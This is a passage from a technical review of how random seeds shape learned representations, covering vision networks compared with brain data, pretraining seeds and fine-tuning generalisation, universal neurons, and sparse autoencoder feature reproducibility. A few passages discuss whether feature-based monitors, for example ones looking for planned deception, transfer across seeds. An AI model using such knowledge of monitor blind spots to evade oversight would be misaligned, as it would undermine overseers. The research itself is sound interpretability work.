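A single score for a layer cannot show which parts of it recur across networks, so Chen and Bonner (2025), in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, scored each dimension separately. They trained 20 copies of ResNet-18, an image classifier, from different starting weights and found the principal components of each layer's activations, which gave 36,596 dimensions.

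For each dimension, they fitted a separate linear regression to predict its values from the activations of each of the other 19 copies, then tested the predictions on images left out of the fit. The dimension's universality score was the median of the 19 correlations. The closer the score is to 1, the better a linear readout can recover the dimension from a typical other copy.

The scores covered the whole range, but most were close to 0. A small minority, found at every depth, were close to 1. Dimensions with high variance tended to have high scores, although some of the ten strongest components in a layer had low scores.

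Some of the scores may be low because the test was difficult. Chen and Bonner used 872 images for regressions with well over a thousand predictors, so they could have missed a weak dimension that was present in the other copies. They also note that principal components are only one way to divide a layer, and that other directions might recur more often.

They then tried to predict the same dimensions from the brain activity of eight people who had viewed the same images. The activity was recorded with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures neural activity indirectly through blood oxygen. Dimensions with higher universality scores also tended to be easier to predict from brain activity, with a rank correlation of 0.61. The correlation fell to 0.29 after the researchers accounted for the order of the components by variance, so a dimension's variance explains much of the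 link but not all of it.

Chen and Bonner found a similar pattern in 19 networks with different designs and in nine with the same design but different training tasks. In the second-to-last layer of those nine, the 100 most universal dimensions arranged images partly by meaning. Their RSA correlation with the similarity of the images' captions was 0.37, compared with 0.00 for the 100 least universal. This suggests that features people can name are more likely than others to recur, though these nine networks differed in training task rather than seed.

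### How well different seeds fit brain data

Mehrer and colleagues warned that a network's good or poor fit to the brain could partly be due to its random seed. They recommended studying groups of networks, as experimenters study groups of participants.

*Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (Leutenegger, 2026) measured how much the seed affects the match between small image classifiers and fMRI recordings of three people viewing 720 images. It tested four learning rules and an untrained network, with five seeds for each, and measured the match by representational similarity analysis (RSA). The standard deviation of the RSA score between seeds was 0.001 to 0.006 in V1 and V2, the first visual areas of the cortex, and 0.002 or less in a later area that responds to objects.

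The seed therefore mattered less than the learning rule. At V1, networks trained by backpropagation, the standard method, averaged 0.022, and untrained networks averaged 0.053. But all these scores are very low. A description of each image by a single number, its brightness, scored 0.054.

The choice of analysis also mattered far more than the seed did. Leutenegger later reported that putting the units on a common scale turned the untrained networks' lead of about 0.03 over backpropagation at V1 into a deficit of 0.011.

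*Beyond Prediction Accuracy* (2026) compared untrained networks with different random seeds in four larger designs. Changing the seed generally affected their match to fMRI data less than training did, though the seed had a larger effect in two older designs, ResNet and VGG, than in a vision transformer. Because the networks were untrained, this result cannot show how much training makes networks with different seeds diverge.

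Two networks can fit the brain about equally well and still have different features. When Chen and Bonner reduced each network to its five or ten most universal dimensions, its RSA similarity to the visual cortex stayed about the same or rose slightly. Networks trained from different seeds could therefore differ in nearly all their other dimensions without much effect on the score. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (2026) compared a broad range of vision models with human visual cortex and found that even very different kinds of networks can have similar scores.

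### Measurement noise and noise ceilings

A network without added randomness gives exactly the same activation each time it receives the same image. A person's recorded response varies from one viewing to the next because of scanner noise and changes in the brain's own activity. Recordings from two people would therefore differ even if their brains encoded images identically.

Noise in brain recordings lowers the measured correlation between two people's dissimilarity matrices. If the noise-free matrices have a correlation of ρ, and the recordings have reliabilities r₁ and r₂ (the correlation between repeated measurements of the same person), the measured correlation will be about ρ√(r₁r₂). For example, if ρ is 0.9 and both reliabilities are 0.3, the measured correlation is only about 0.27, which is 7% shared variance. The 44% shared variance for All-CNN-C corresponds to a correlation of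 about 0.67, so the networks would look much more alike than the people, even though the people's noise-free matrices are more similar.

Researchers estimate a noise ceiling, the highest score a perfect model could get given the noise in the data. For RSA, they commonly get a lower estimate by correlating each person's dissimilarity matrix with the average of everyone else's. They get a higher estimate by including the person's own matrix in the average.

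The higher estimate is misleading when there are few participants. With Leutenegger's three, it was 0.57 at V1 and still 0.55 after he shuffled the image labels separately for each person, because each person's own data made up a third of the average. The lower estimate was 0.051 and fell to zero after shuffling.

Shared noise in two people's recordings can also make their brains look more alike. Two of the participants saw the images in the same order, so slow changes during a scanning run affected their recordings similarly. In one object-selective area, the correlation between them was 0.062 for all pairs of images but 0.023 after Leutenegger excluded pairs shown in the same run.

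A noise ceiling computed from one person's repeated recordings measures how noisy the data are, while the similarity between people also depends on how much their brains differ. Feather, Khosla and colleagues (2025) argue in *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* that studies should report both measures. Their proposed test corrects for noise, then checks whether a model differs from individual brains more than those brains differ from each other.

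By this standard, models match individual brains about 90% as well as those brains match each other on some visual data from monkeys and people, but much less well in part of the monkey frontal cortex. Feather and colleagues write that a model could match a brain better than another individual's brain does, either because the model resembles an average brain or because the data are too limited to reveal its faults. They also suggest a stricter test for models of individual variation, in which copies of the model would have to differ from one another in the same way real animals do.

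Networks also contribute uncertainty to comparisons with brains. In *Accounting for the reliability of deep neural networks in representational modeling*, Chen and Bonner (2024) propose a ceiling of √(rₓrᵧ), where rₓ is a dimension's consistency across seeds and rᵧ is the reliability of the brain data. If these are 0.25 and 0.64, the ceiling is 0.4, compared with 0.8 if only the brain data were unreliable. This ceiling makes sense for judging a network design as a model of the brain. But for someone probing a single trained network, a dimension found in no other seed is still a real part of that network.

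Researchers can also check whether differences between people's brain responses are more than noise by relating them to behavior measured outside the scanner. *High-dimensional structure underlying individual differences in naturalistic visual experience* found that differences in people's cortical responses correlated with differences in how they described what they had seen. By contrast, *Alignment of visual brain encoding models with individual perceptual similarity judgments* (2026) found no clear link between how similarly two people judged 100 images and how similar their fMRI responses were. With only eight people, that study could easily have missed a modest relationship.

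### Which comparisons are like for like

*Predicting upcoming visual features during eye movements yields scene representations* (2025) reports the human measure closest to Mehrer's consistency. It is the share of variance in each person's dissimilarity matrix that is explained by the average matrix of the other people. Mehrer's consistency is also a share of variance, but it compares single networks. Averaging several people removes some of the noise and some of the individual differences, so the two percentages do not mean the same thing.

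*Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization* compared individuals directly, by correlating the dissimilarity matrices of eight people in 360 patches of cortex. Agreement was strongest in early visual areas and weaker in areas such as prefrontal cortex, much as consistency between networks falls with depth. But agreement was also higher in the more reliable patches, and comparing repeated viewings by the same person produced a similar map. Much of the decline could therefore be due to noise.

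Petre, Lindquist and Wager report the opposite trend in *Cortical maps diverge, representations converge along cortical hierarchy*. In 414 people, the similarities among activity patterns converged across individuals in higher-order cortex, even though the patterns themselves were laid out differently in each person. If this is right, Mehrer's finding that similarity between networks falls with depth is a poor guide to the human cortex, and people can encode similar information in different places, just as two networks can after their units are reordered.

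Recordings from single neurons allow a finer comparison. Kar and DiCarlo (2025), in *Inter-individual Variability in Primate Inferior Temporal Cortex Representations*, recorded how neurons in a high-level visual area of eight macaques responded to 640 images. Some neurons in different monkeys responded almost identically, but many had no close match. Linear regression from one monkey's neurons to another's explained about 60% of the variance, after adjusting for the limited number of neurons recorded. This figure measures how well a fitted map predicts responses, so it is not directly comparable to the 62% for AlexNet's fc6 layer, which comes from comparing distances without fitting a map.

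In *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms*, Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2025) come closest to a like-for-like comparison because they applied many of the same methods to networks, mice and people. Their networks were copies of an AlexNet-based model of mouse visual cortex that differed in their starting weights and the order of their training data, with noise similar to that of real neurons added to the units.

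In networks, mice and people, matching individual units gave the worst predictions from one individual to another, and linear regression did considerably better. For networks and mice, predictions improved further when the method allowed for the nonlinear step between a neuron's input and its output. In the networks, the values before this step were close to linearly related between seeds, more so than the values after it. Predictions for people did not improve in this way, perhaps because fMRI is too coarse to show it.

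These results can be used to compare which kinds of map work best in each group. They do not show whether networks or people differ more, because the data differed in amount and type. The network data were complete recordings for 10,000 images, while the mouse data covered 118 stimuli and a small sample of neurons. Thobani and colleagues also question whether changes in starting weights and data order resemble the causes of variation between brains.

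## What the pretraining seed changes in a language model's later learning

Most language models go through two stages of training. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text from a large general collection. Fine-tuning then trains it further on a smaller set of examples for a particular task. Models pretrained from different random seeds can learn different things in fine-tuning, even if they predict text equally well.

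### Stable scores, unstable answers

Pretraining is expensive, so researchers rarely repeat it. In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) pretrained BERT 25 times, changing only the starting weights and the order of the data. They then fine-tuned each copy five times on standard language tasks. On all but one task, models from different pretraining runs gave the same answer about 90% of the time or more. On average, models from the same pretraining run agreed only one or two percentage points more often.

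The pretraining seed mattered more on trick sentences unlike those in the fine-tuning data. Models agreed on these 88% of the time if they shared a pretraining run and 82% of the time if they did not. Accuracy varied by nearly 20 points across pretraining seeds.

In another test, Sellam and colleagues trained a classifier on BERT's activations to identify whom a pronoun refers to, leaving BERT itself unchanged, much as with a probe. Accuracy was about 63% for every pretraining seed. But the correlation between the classifier's gender bias for 60 occupations and the actual gender balance in those jobs ranged from 0.1 to 0.7 across seeds. Two classifiers can therefore be similarly accurate while one relies much more on a stereotype.

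Van der Wal and colleagues found a similar mix of stability and variation in their Pythia models, with ten seeds at each of five sizes. Overall accuracy varied little between seeds, and so did the scores of probes for grammar, sentiment and topic. Models trained from different seeds agreed only moderately on individual multiple-choice answers. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement peaked at about 0.7 early in training and then settled at about 0.5. The researchers fitted new probes to each model, so the stable probe scores do not show that a probe fitted to one seed would work on another.

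Two of the 50 runs, both with 410 million weights, were outliers in which loss spiked and accuracy dropped. The researchers summarised the weights at each checkpoint with simple statistics and sorted the checkpoints into five states. Stable runs passed through the states in order, while the two outliers skipped one state and later returned to an earlier one. The outliers departed from the usual order well before their accuracy fell, but the method needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps to predict final performance reliably.

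### Learning a map of cities from 278 seeds

Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, studied differences between models that barely show in the loss. They built an artificial world of 5,175 cities and trained small six-layer transformers on statements about them, such as "dist(p_6400, p_8995)=728", which gives the distance between two cities. The statements never give the cities' coordinates, so a model has to infer a map from them.

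Yang and Park pretrained 278 copies of the same network, changing only the starting weights and data order. They then fine-tuned each copy on a new task, giving the angle between the line from one city to a second and the line from a third to a fourth. An answer counted as correct if it was within 10 degrees of the true angle. In each fine-tuning example, the four cities were either all in the Americas or all in the rest of the world. The test combined cities from both groups, so a model needed to place both groups on a common map.

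The final pretraining losses all fell within a 5% band, but accuracy on the mixed test ranged from 0.07 to 0.50. Guessing at random would score 0.06, and always giving the most common angle would score 0.10. Yang and Park counted only scores above 0.205 as generalisation, because models that had never seen the two groups together could reach 0.20. Of the 278 runs, 62 passed this threshold, 15 scored at least 0.30 and three scored at least 0.40.

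Accuracy on the familiar kind of question did not reliably predict which runs would generalise. Its correlation with accuracy on the mixed test was 0.51, but most runs scored high on the familiar questions (the median was 0.89) whether or not they generalised. Pretraining loss was no better a predictor. Its correlation with accuracy on the mixed test was −0.41, and the 27 runs with the lowest loss included only two of the 15 best generalisers, when a random choice of 27 runs would include one or two.

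To test whether small differences in loss explained the results, Yang and Park fine-tuned each of 266 runs from the checkpoint where it first reached a common loss. Accuracy still ranged from 0.08 to 0.45.

When Yang and Park fine-tuned 43 randomly chosen pretrained models ten times each, the pretraining seed accounted for 74% of the variance in accuracy, more than chance in fine-tuning did. They also took ten pretraining runs and paired each one's starting weights with the others' data orders. A run's original score did not predict how well its starting weights or its data order would do in these new combinations. The best new combination scored 0.36, although the two runs it came from had scored 0.30 and 0.25. Each combination was pretrained only once, so individual scores are uncertain, but the experiment gives no evidence that certain starting weights are good regardless of data order.

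### Supplying the true map

Yang and Park suspected that the runs differed in the maps they had learned. To test whether a good map would be enough, they gave the model each city's true coordinates. A learned linear function turned the coordinates into a list of 128 numbers, the width of the model's activations. They added this list to the residual stream at the last digit of the city's name, before every layer except the first, throughout both pretraining and fine-tuning. Average accuracy on the mixed test rose from 0.17 to 0.90.

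The added numbers also gave each city a distinctive label, which might have helped regardless of the map. To test this, Yang and Park shuffled the coordinates, giving each city a fixed but wrong position. Accuracy stayed at 0.17, so the gain came from the correct geometry.

These models had different training settings from the 278 runs, so their scores are not directly comparable. The experiment also supplies a perfect map from outside, so it shows that such a map is sufficient, but not that poor runs fail because they lack one.

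### Copying a good run's internal states

A more direct test is to take a map that one run learned and give it to another. Yang and Park chose one of the three best runs as a teacher and two poor runs as recipients. They first continued each recipient's pretraining on ordinary statements, with an added penalty:

L = ||h₅(x; recipient) − h₅(x; teacher)||².

Here h₅ is the activation after the fifth layer for the text x. The teacher's weights stay fixed, so training moves the recipient's activations towards the teacher's. Yang and Park then fine-tuned the recipient on the angle task, still applying the penalty.

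For comparison, they trained the recipients to copy only the teacher's output probabilities for the next piece of text. The table gives accuracy on the mixed test.

| Treatment | Recipient 1 | Recipient 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 0.096 | 0.075 |
| Copying outputs | 0.073 | 0.073 |
| Copying outputs, with five times the weight | 0.110 | 0.104 |
| Copying internal states | 0.280 | 0.271 |

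Copying the teacher's outputs made the recipient's predictions more like the teacher's. But the two models already agreed on the most likely next piece of text 81% of the time, so the recipient may have had little left to learn from those outputs.

The benefit depended on keeping the penalty during fine-tuning. When Yang and Park dropped it after the first stage, one recipient reached 0.20 and then fell to 0.13, and the other reached only 0.10. Holding a recipient to its own original activations did not help, so the benefit required both the teacher's map and a limit on changes during fine-tuning.

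Another experiment used models whose pretraining text never related the Americas to the rest of the world. None of 30 fine-tuning runs on these models scored above 0.20. Training on the missing statements afterwards produced no successes in 25 runs. Copying the internal states of a teacher that had seen both groups together raised accuracy to 0.32, while copying its outputs left it at 0.08. The fine-tuning examples still kept the groups apart, so the relation between them must have come from the teacher's activations.

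It is less clear what makes a good teacher. When Yang and Park copied 274 runs into one recipient, the recipient's accuracy correlated at 0.70 with the teacher's own accuracy, measured while a penalty limited changes to the teacher's activations. In a test with 29 teachers, the recipient's accuracy correlated at −0.21 with the teacher's accuracy after ordinary fine-tuning. Yang and Park argue that ordinary fine-tuning can reshape a model's map, so the teacher's score reflects both the original map and the changes to it.

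*Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes* (Han, 2026) seems to find the opposite, but it tested what a model could already do, whereas Yang and Park started with working models and tested what they could learn next. Han damaged a language model and tried to repair it by matching the original's internal activations. CKA reached about 0.99, but the model still predicted text very badly, since its performance also depends on the layers that use those activations. Matching the original's outputs restored its performance almost completely.

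### Why the teacher's coordinates come too

The penalty compares activations coordinate by coordinate, so it trains the recipient to match where the teacher's features are as well as what they represent. Suppose the teacher stores a city's east–west position in coordinate 1 and its north–south position in coordinate 2, and the recipient has the same map with the coordinates swapped. A city at (3, 1) in the teacher is at (1, 3) in the recipient. The two activations contain the same information, but the penalty is (1 − 3)² + (3 − 1)² = 8. To bring it to zero, training has to swap the two features in the recipient.

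Han proves more generally that rotating the recipient's activations can change this kind of penalty, even when the next layer's weights undo the rotation. When Han randomly rotated the activations of one layer of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, the squared difference between the rotated and original activations was about 700,000, while CKA stayed at 1.

If the penalty becomes small enough, a probe trained on the teacher's fifth layer should work on the recipient's fifth layer without translation. This remains a prediction, because Yang and Park measured learning on the angle task and did not test such a probe.

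Other penalties train a student model to match how the teacher arranges inputs relative to each other, without requiring the same coordinates. Bhattarai, Amjad and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge distillation through geometry-aware representational alignment*, trained small language models from larger ones using either Procrustes distance or differences in the dot products between activations. They report gains of up to two percentage points over existing methods. Using such a penalty between models trained from different seeds would show whether matching the arrangement alone produces the benefit Yang and Park found. The teacher's coordinates probably contribute little, since a network with reordered coordinates can compute the same function.

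### A partial replication in Pythia

Yang and Park repeated the copying experiment with the ten seeds of Pythia at 160 million and 410 million weights. They invented 400 people, 60 cities and 20 countries, and fine-tuned the models on which city each person lives in and which country each city is in. For 240 of the people, the training text also included the question of which country the person lives in. Yang and Park then tested the models on this question for the other 160, which required combining the person's city with that city's country. Chance accuracy was 0.05.

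After ordinary fine-tuning, accuracy ranged from 0.21 to 0.32 across the smaller models and from 0.30 to 0.54 across the larger ones. Copying the tenth of 12 layers from a model with a strong seed raised the worst small model's accuracy from 0.22 to 0.40. Holding the same layer close to the model's own earlier activations gave 0.26. Copying the second layer did no better than that control.

In models with 410 million weights, Yang and Park copied layer 20 or 22 of 24 from two teachers into two weak recipients. Average accuracy rose from 0.28 to between 0.47 and 0.56 in one recipient, and from 0.37 to between 0.48 and 0.55 in the other. In 22 of 24 combinations of teacher, recipient, layer and penalty strength, every run with copying scored higher than every control run. As before, copying outputs had little effect.

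These results make it less likely that the effect is limited to the world of cities. But the task was artificial, and a first attempt with models of 410 million weights, using earlier layers and stronger penalties, did no better than the control. Because Yang and Park chose deeper layers and weaker penalties after that attempt, a test of those settings on new seeds would be more convincing. The evidence also comes from few good runs, since only 15 of the 278 city models scored 0.30 or more and the Pythia experiments used three recipients.

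### Equal loss and the features a monitor reads

Loss is an average over all the text, so two models can have the same loss while predicting different parts of the text well. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the next-word probabilities of five Pythia models at each size, each trained from a different seed. Between about steps 256 and 2,000, the models' predictions became less alike even as each model's loss fell. The larger models' predictions later became more alike again, while those of the smallest models ended about as different as they had started.

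The differences were greatest for rare words, on which models trained from different seeds ended further apart than before training. This is a concern for monitoring, because a monitor may look for something rare in training text, such as a planned deception. The larger models' convergence suggests that the problem could shrink with size, but the largest had only 410 million weights, and models can agree in their outputs without sharing the same features.

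Equal loss is better evidence that two seeds share a feature when ordinary prediction constantly needs that feature. A model that could not tell nouns from verbs would predict text worse, and van der Wal and colleagues' probes recovered parts of speech about equally well from every seed. Even when two seeds share a feature, a monitor built for one may have to be adapted for the other. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) found that dictionary features fitted to one Pythia-70M seed failed on others until he rotated the activations to match.

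The city models show that a feature can also take a form that works well enough for pretraining but poorly for a new use. Their pretraining text freely related the two groups of cities, yet most of the models could not combine the groups in the angle task. So even if models trained from different seeds have equal loss, a monitor may not find a usable version of a feature in all of them.

A model's activations may help somewhat in predicting how well it will generalise after fine-tuning. Yang and Park fitted a linear probe to each city model before fine-tuning to predict the answer to the angle task. The 27 runs with the best probe scores included only seven of the 15 best generalisers, though the 27 runs with the lowest loss included only two. With so few good runs, the probe's advantage over loss is uncertain.

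## How many neurons and dictionary features match across seeds

Researchers match features individually to find out whether each one has a counterpart in another training run. Someone who wants to monitor a single feature needs to know this, and losses and similarity indices don't show it because they describe a whole model or layer.

When researchers train a small language model again from a new seed, only about 1% to 6% of its neurons have a close counterpart in the original. Other studies keep the model and retrain only its dictionary, the set of features that a sparse autoencoder finds in the model's activations. In those studies, the share of dictionary features that match has ranged from about 1% to over 90%.

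### How matching works

To compare neurons, researchers run the same inputs through both networks and correlate each neuron in one with each neuron in the other. Two neurons that respond to the same inputs have a correlation near 1, whatever their positions in the networks.

Researchers can compare dictionary features more quickly when both dictionaries describe the same network. Each feature is a direction in that network's activation space, so they can compute the cosine of the angle between two features without running any inputs. This cosine means little between independently trained networks, because their axes do not correspond.

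The next step is to pair the features up. Suppose networks A and B have two neurons each, with these correlations:

| | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| A2 | 0.8 | 0.3 |

The simplest rule pairs each neuron in A with its best match in B, so A1 and A2 are both paired with B1. A one-to-one assignment uses each neuron in B only once and maximizes the total correlation. It pairs A1 with B2 and A2 with B1, for a total of 1.4, compared with 1.2 for the alternative. The Hungarian algorithm finds this assignment efficiently in large networks.

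Researchers then count the pairs above a threshold. With a threshold of 0.7, both neurons in A have a match under the best-match rule, but only A2 has one under the one-to-one rule. The choice of rule often matters less in large dictionaries. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* that the two rules selected nearly the same features.

Most dictionary studies use a cosine threshold of 0.7, which allows angles of up to about 46 degrees. EleutherAI, a research group that studies language models, chose this threshold because it excluded over 99% of the features on which two versions of its matching procedure disagreed.

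The result should be compared with a chance baseline, because the best match among thousands of random candidates can look fairly similar. Among n random directions in d dimensions, the highest cosine with a given direction is roughly √(2 ln n / d). For 8,192 features in 512 dimensions, this is about 0.19, far below 0.7. Liu's *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* derives a more precise formula that came within 0.03% of measured baselines.

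For neurons, the usual baseline is a random mixing of one network's neurons, much like the random rotation that de Varda and colleagues used.

### Neurons in retrained networks

*Convergent Learning* (Li, Yosinski and colleagues, 2015) matched neurons between separately trained networks one to one, one to several, and group to group. Some neurons had a single counterpart in the other network, while others matched only as part of a group. For example, two neurons in one network might together carry the same information as two neurons in another, even though each neuron mixes that information differently.

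Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, applied one-to-one comparisons to language models. They took five copies of GPT-2 medium trained from different seeds and ran them on 100 million tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each neuron i in one copy, they computed its excess correlation:

excess(i) = average over the other copies of (highest correlation with any neuron − highest correlation with any random mixture of neurons).

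A neuron counted as universal if its excess correlation was above 0.5. Only 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (about 1.3%) met this threshold. The share was similar in Pythia-160M and higher, at 4.2%, in GPT-2 small. Most neurons had about the same highest correlation in every other seed, so a neuron with a close match in one seed usually had close matches in the rest. Matching neurons also tended to be at similar depths.

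Many of the universal neurons have a clear role. One responds when the previous token contains a comma, another to medical text, and others track a token's position in the passage. Universal neurons are usually inactive but occasionally respond strongly, as expected of neurons that each detect one specific thing.

Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, followed five copies of GPT-2 small through training, compared one copy with each of the others and averaged the results. The share of universal neurons was 4.74% after 100,000 steps, 5.56% after 200,000 and 5.71% after 300,000. The cutoff affected the share more than training time did. At 300,000 steps, the share was 11.33% when the required excess was 0.4 and 2.41% when it was 0.6. Over 80% of the neurons that were universal at one checkpoint were still universal at the next, and over 90% were in the last two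 layers.

Nandan and colleagues also set the outputs of universal neurons to zero, which changed the model's predictions substantially, especially when the neurons were in the first layer. They report that removing all the other neurons, about 95% of the total, changed the predictions very little, a surprising result that needs replication.

A monitor that reads a single neuron would therefore usually have no closely matching neuron to read in a network retrained from a different seed. The feature that the original neuron detects may still be present, but spread across several neurons. Sparse autoencoders are meant to find such features.

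### How a sparse autoencoder builds a dictionary

A layer can represent more features than it has units by giving them overlapping directions. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate these features by describing each activation as a sum of a few directions from a long list. Gerasimov and colleagues write it as

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec.

The layer's activation is h, the rebuilt activation is ĥ, and z is a much longer list than h, with one value for each dictionary feature. The function σ makes most of the values in z zero and the rest positive. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one dictionary feature, and the matching row of W_enc determines which activations switch that feature on. In GPT-2 small, for example, h has 768 numbers, and z might have 16,384, of which only 64 are above zero for each token.

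Training makes the following loss as small as possible:

L = ||h − ĥ||² + α L_reg(z).

The first part measures how badly the autoencoder rebuilds the activation. The second part penalizes it for using many features at once, and α sets the strength of this penalty. In the original design, σ is ReLU and L_reg is the sum of the values in z, known as an L1 penalty. A newer design, TopK, keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero, so it needs no penalty.

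The order of a dictionary's features is arbitrary, like the order of a network's hidden units, and matching corrects for that. But the loss also has many local minima (solutions that no small change can improve), and different starting weights can lead to different minima. These solutions may contain different features even when they reconstruct the activations equally well.

### Two dictionaries for the same network

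Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, measured how much a dictionary's starting weights affect the features it learns. They trained TopK dictionaries on the same network and the same data in the same order, changing only those weights. They matched features once by their columns in W_dec and once by their rows in W_enc. A feature counted as shared only if both matchings gave it the same partner and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7.

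For one layer of Pythia-160M, two dictionaries of 32,768 features shared 42% of them. EleutherAI's earlier post on the project gave 53% for the same layer and dictionary size. For one layer of the much larger Llama 3 8B, dictionaries of about 131,000 features shared only 30%.

Some of the unshared features were meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a short description predicted well when it would be active. Its assigned partner in the other dictionary had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 with it and responded to characters inside longer words. Even among nine dictionaries for the Pythia layer, about 35% of an average dictionary's features appeared in none of the other eight. A single dictionary can therefore miss features that a person would find useful.

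Paulo and Belrose found that overlap fell as dictionaries grew. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) found the same in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, using activations from a Google model that turns a text into a list of 3,072 numbers. They compared two TopK dictionaries trained from different seeds at each of three sizes, matching features one-to-one by their W_dec directions alone.

| Features in dictionary | Active at once (k) | Features matched | Share matched |
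|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 470 | 91.8% |
| 4,096 | 32 | 3,564 | 87.0% |
| 32,768 | 64 | 17,856 | 54.5% |

The share of matched features fell, but their number rose almost fortyfold. Part of the fall at the largest size may come from the doubling of k there, since a higher k also tends to reduce agreement.

Peng and colleagues argue that the activations are built from a fixed set of "atomic" features, and that larger dictionaries recover more of them, starting with the most common. If so, the common features in a small dictionary should reappear in every larger one. About 73% of the features in the 4,096-feature dictionary reappeared in all five larger dictionaries, the largest of which had 131,072 features. In the larger dictionaries, common features were also more likely than rare ones to persist in this way. The theory would explain why overlap falls as dictionaries grow, since larger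 dictionaries add rarer features, which are harder to find reliably.

It also predicts that larger dictionaries should keep finding more stable features, but *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) found little such growth. The study used transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but predict a layer's output from its input. On a layer of Gemma 3 4B, only about 22,000 of a transcoder's million features recurred across seeds. In most of the set-ups, more than half of the recurring features were neurons of the original model. The two results may differ because that layer has individual neurons that a dictionary can recover, whereas Peng and colleagues studied a model's final output.

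Other studies report both higher and lower match rates. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) found that an average of 93.3% of features matched across seeds in dictionaries of only 15 features. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) found matches for just 1.1% to 3.9% of features in Gemma and Llama models, counting two features as a match only if each was the other's nearest neighbour. This rule is strict, but Gerasimov and colleagues' comparison of matching rules suggests that strictness alone would not produce such low figures, so the dictionaries themselves probably agreed poorly.

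Overlap can also rise with dictionary size. Gerasimov and colleagues found that, in an early layer of GPT-2, the share of highly reproducible features rose from 34% to 39% as the dictionary grew from 16,384 to 65,536 features.

### Reappearance across 96 dictionaries

Comparing two dictionaries cannot distinguish a feature that appears in half of all runs from one that appears in nearly all of them. Gerasimov and colleagues therefore trained 96 TopK dictionaries of 16,384 features on one layer of a single GPT-2 model, changing only the starting weights. For each feature in a chosen dictionary, they counted how many of the other 95 contained a feature with a cosine of at least 0.7. Dividing the count by 95 gives an estimate of its reappearance probability:

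p̂ = (number of other dictionaries with a match) / 95.

The average was about 0.75, so two of these dictionaries typically share about three quarters of their features. Paulo and Belrose found much lower shares, 30% or 42%, but they used a stricter rule and different models, layers and dictionary sizes. Gerasimov and colleagues called a feature stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. Roughly half the features were stable and a tenth were unstable.

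Stable features often detected phrases, grammatical roles or groups of related words, such as "so as to", reflexive pronouns or words about teenagers. Unstable features more often detected spelling, such as words that start with "Tor" or "Div". In feature descriptions written by a language model, the word "substring" appeared for 39% of unstable features and 11% of stable ones. Using only the descriptions, GPT-5 correctly classified features as stable or unstable 88% of the time in a balanced test of 100 features.

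Gerasimov and colleagues then tested how much the stable and unstable features mattered. They removed features from the dictionary's output, put the rebuilt activation back into GPT-2 and measured how well the model predicted the next token. Unstable features were active on only 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, so they removed four unstable features for every stable one to compensate.

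Even so, removing unstable features reduced the quality of the rebuilt activations only slightly and had a modest effect on predictions. Removing far fewer stable features did much more damage. The comparison controlled for how often features were active but not for how strongly, and stable features were more likely to reach very high values. It also averaged over ordinary text, so a feature that matters only in rare situations could look unimportant.

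As a control, the researchers trained dictionaries on a GPT-2 model with random weights. Few features were stable, but automatically written descriptions of them could still score highly. A high-scoring description is therefore weak evidence that a feature reflects something the model has learned, and the feature's reappearance in several dictionaries is better evidence.

### Shared subspaces that each seed divides differently

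An unstable feature might be missing from the other dictionaries, or they might have divided the same part of activation space in another way. For example, suppose one dictionary describes a three-dimensional region with the directions

(1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1),

and another describes it with

(2/3, 2/3, −1/3), (2/3, −1/3, 2/3) and (−1/3, 2/3, 2/3).

The highest cosine between the two sets is 2/3, so no feature has a match at a threshold of 0.7. But both sets cover exactly the same region, and someone who knows the whole region can translate one description into the other.

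Gerasimov and colleagues found evidence of this in GPT-2. They took the main directions covered by the unstable features in one dictionary and measured how much of another dictionary's unstable features lay within them. If X holds the other dictionary's unstable directions and P projects onto the r main directions of the first, the share is

||PX||² / ||X||².

This was nearly as high as the result with the other dictionary's own main directions. The unstable features of different seeds therefore occupy much the same subspace, even though individual features rarely match.

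However, the subspace is large. The unstable features spread over an effective 59% to 65% of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, compared with about 80% for an equal number of stable features. On average, a random subspace with 60% of the dimensions would contain about 60% of any direction's squared length. Knowing the subspace therefore narrows down an unstable feature's direction much less than the three-dimensional example suggests.

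To test whether this mechanism could produce unstable features, Gerasimov and colleagues made artificial data from 100 known features. Eighty pointed in general directions in a 32-dimensional space, and the other 20 all lay in one plane. Dictionaries trained from different seeds recovered the 80 almost perfectly. The features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, although the dictionaries recovered much of the plane itself. Crowding many features into a few dimensions is therefore enough to make them unstable, but the researchers caution that unstable features in real models may not all arise this way.

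### Training length, sparsity and weight penalties

Dictionaries keep becoming more alike long after their reconstruction error levels off, so a low error does not show that the features have settled. Liu trained dictionaries on a small transformer that does arithmetic. The error levelled off by the 20th pass through the data, when the dictionaries agreed no better than random ones. Agreement kept rising for more than 1,000 passes, and the average best cosine similarity reached 0.73, or 2.44 times the random baseline.

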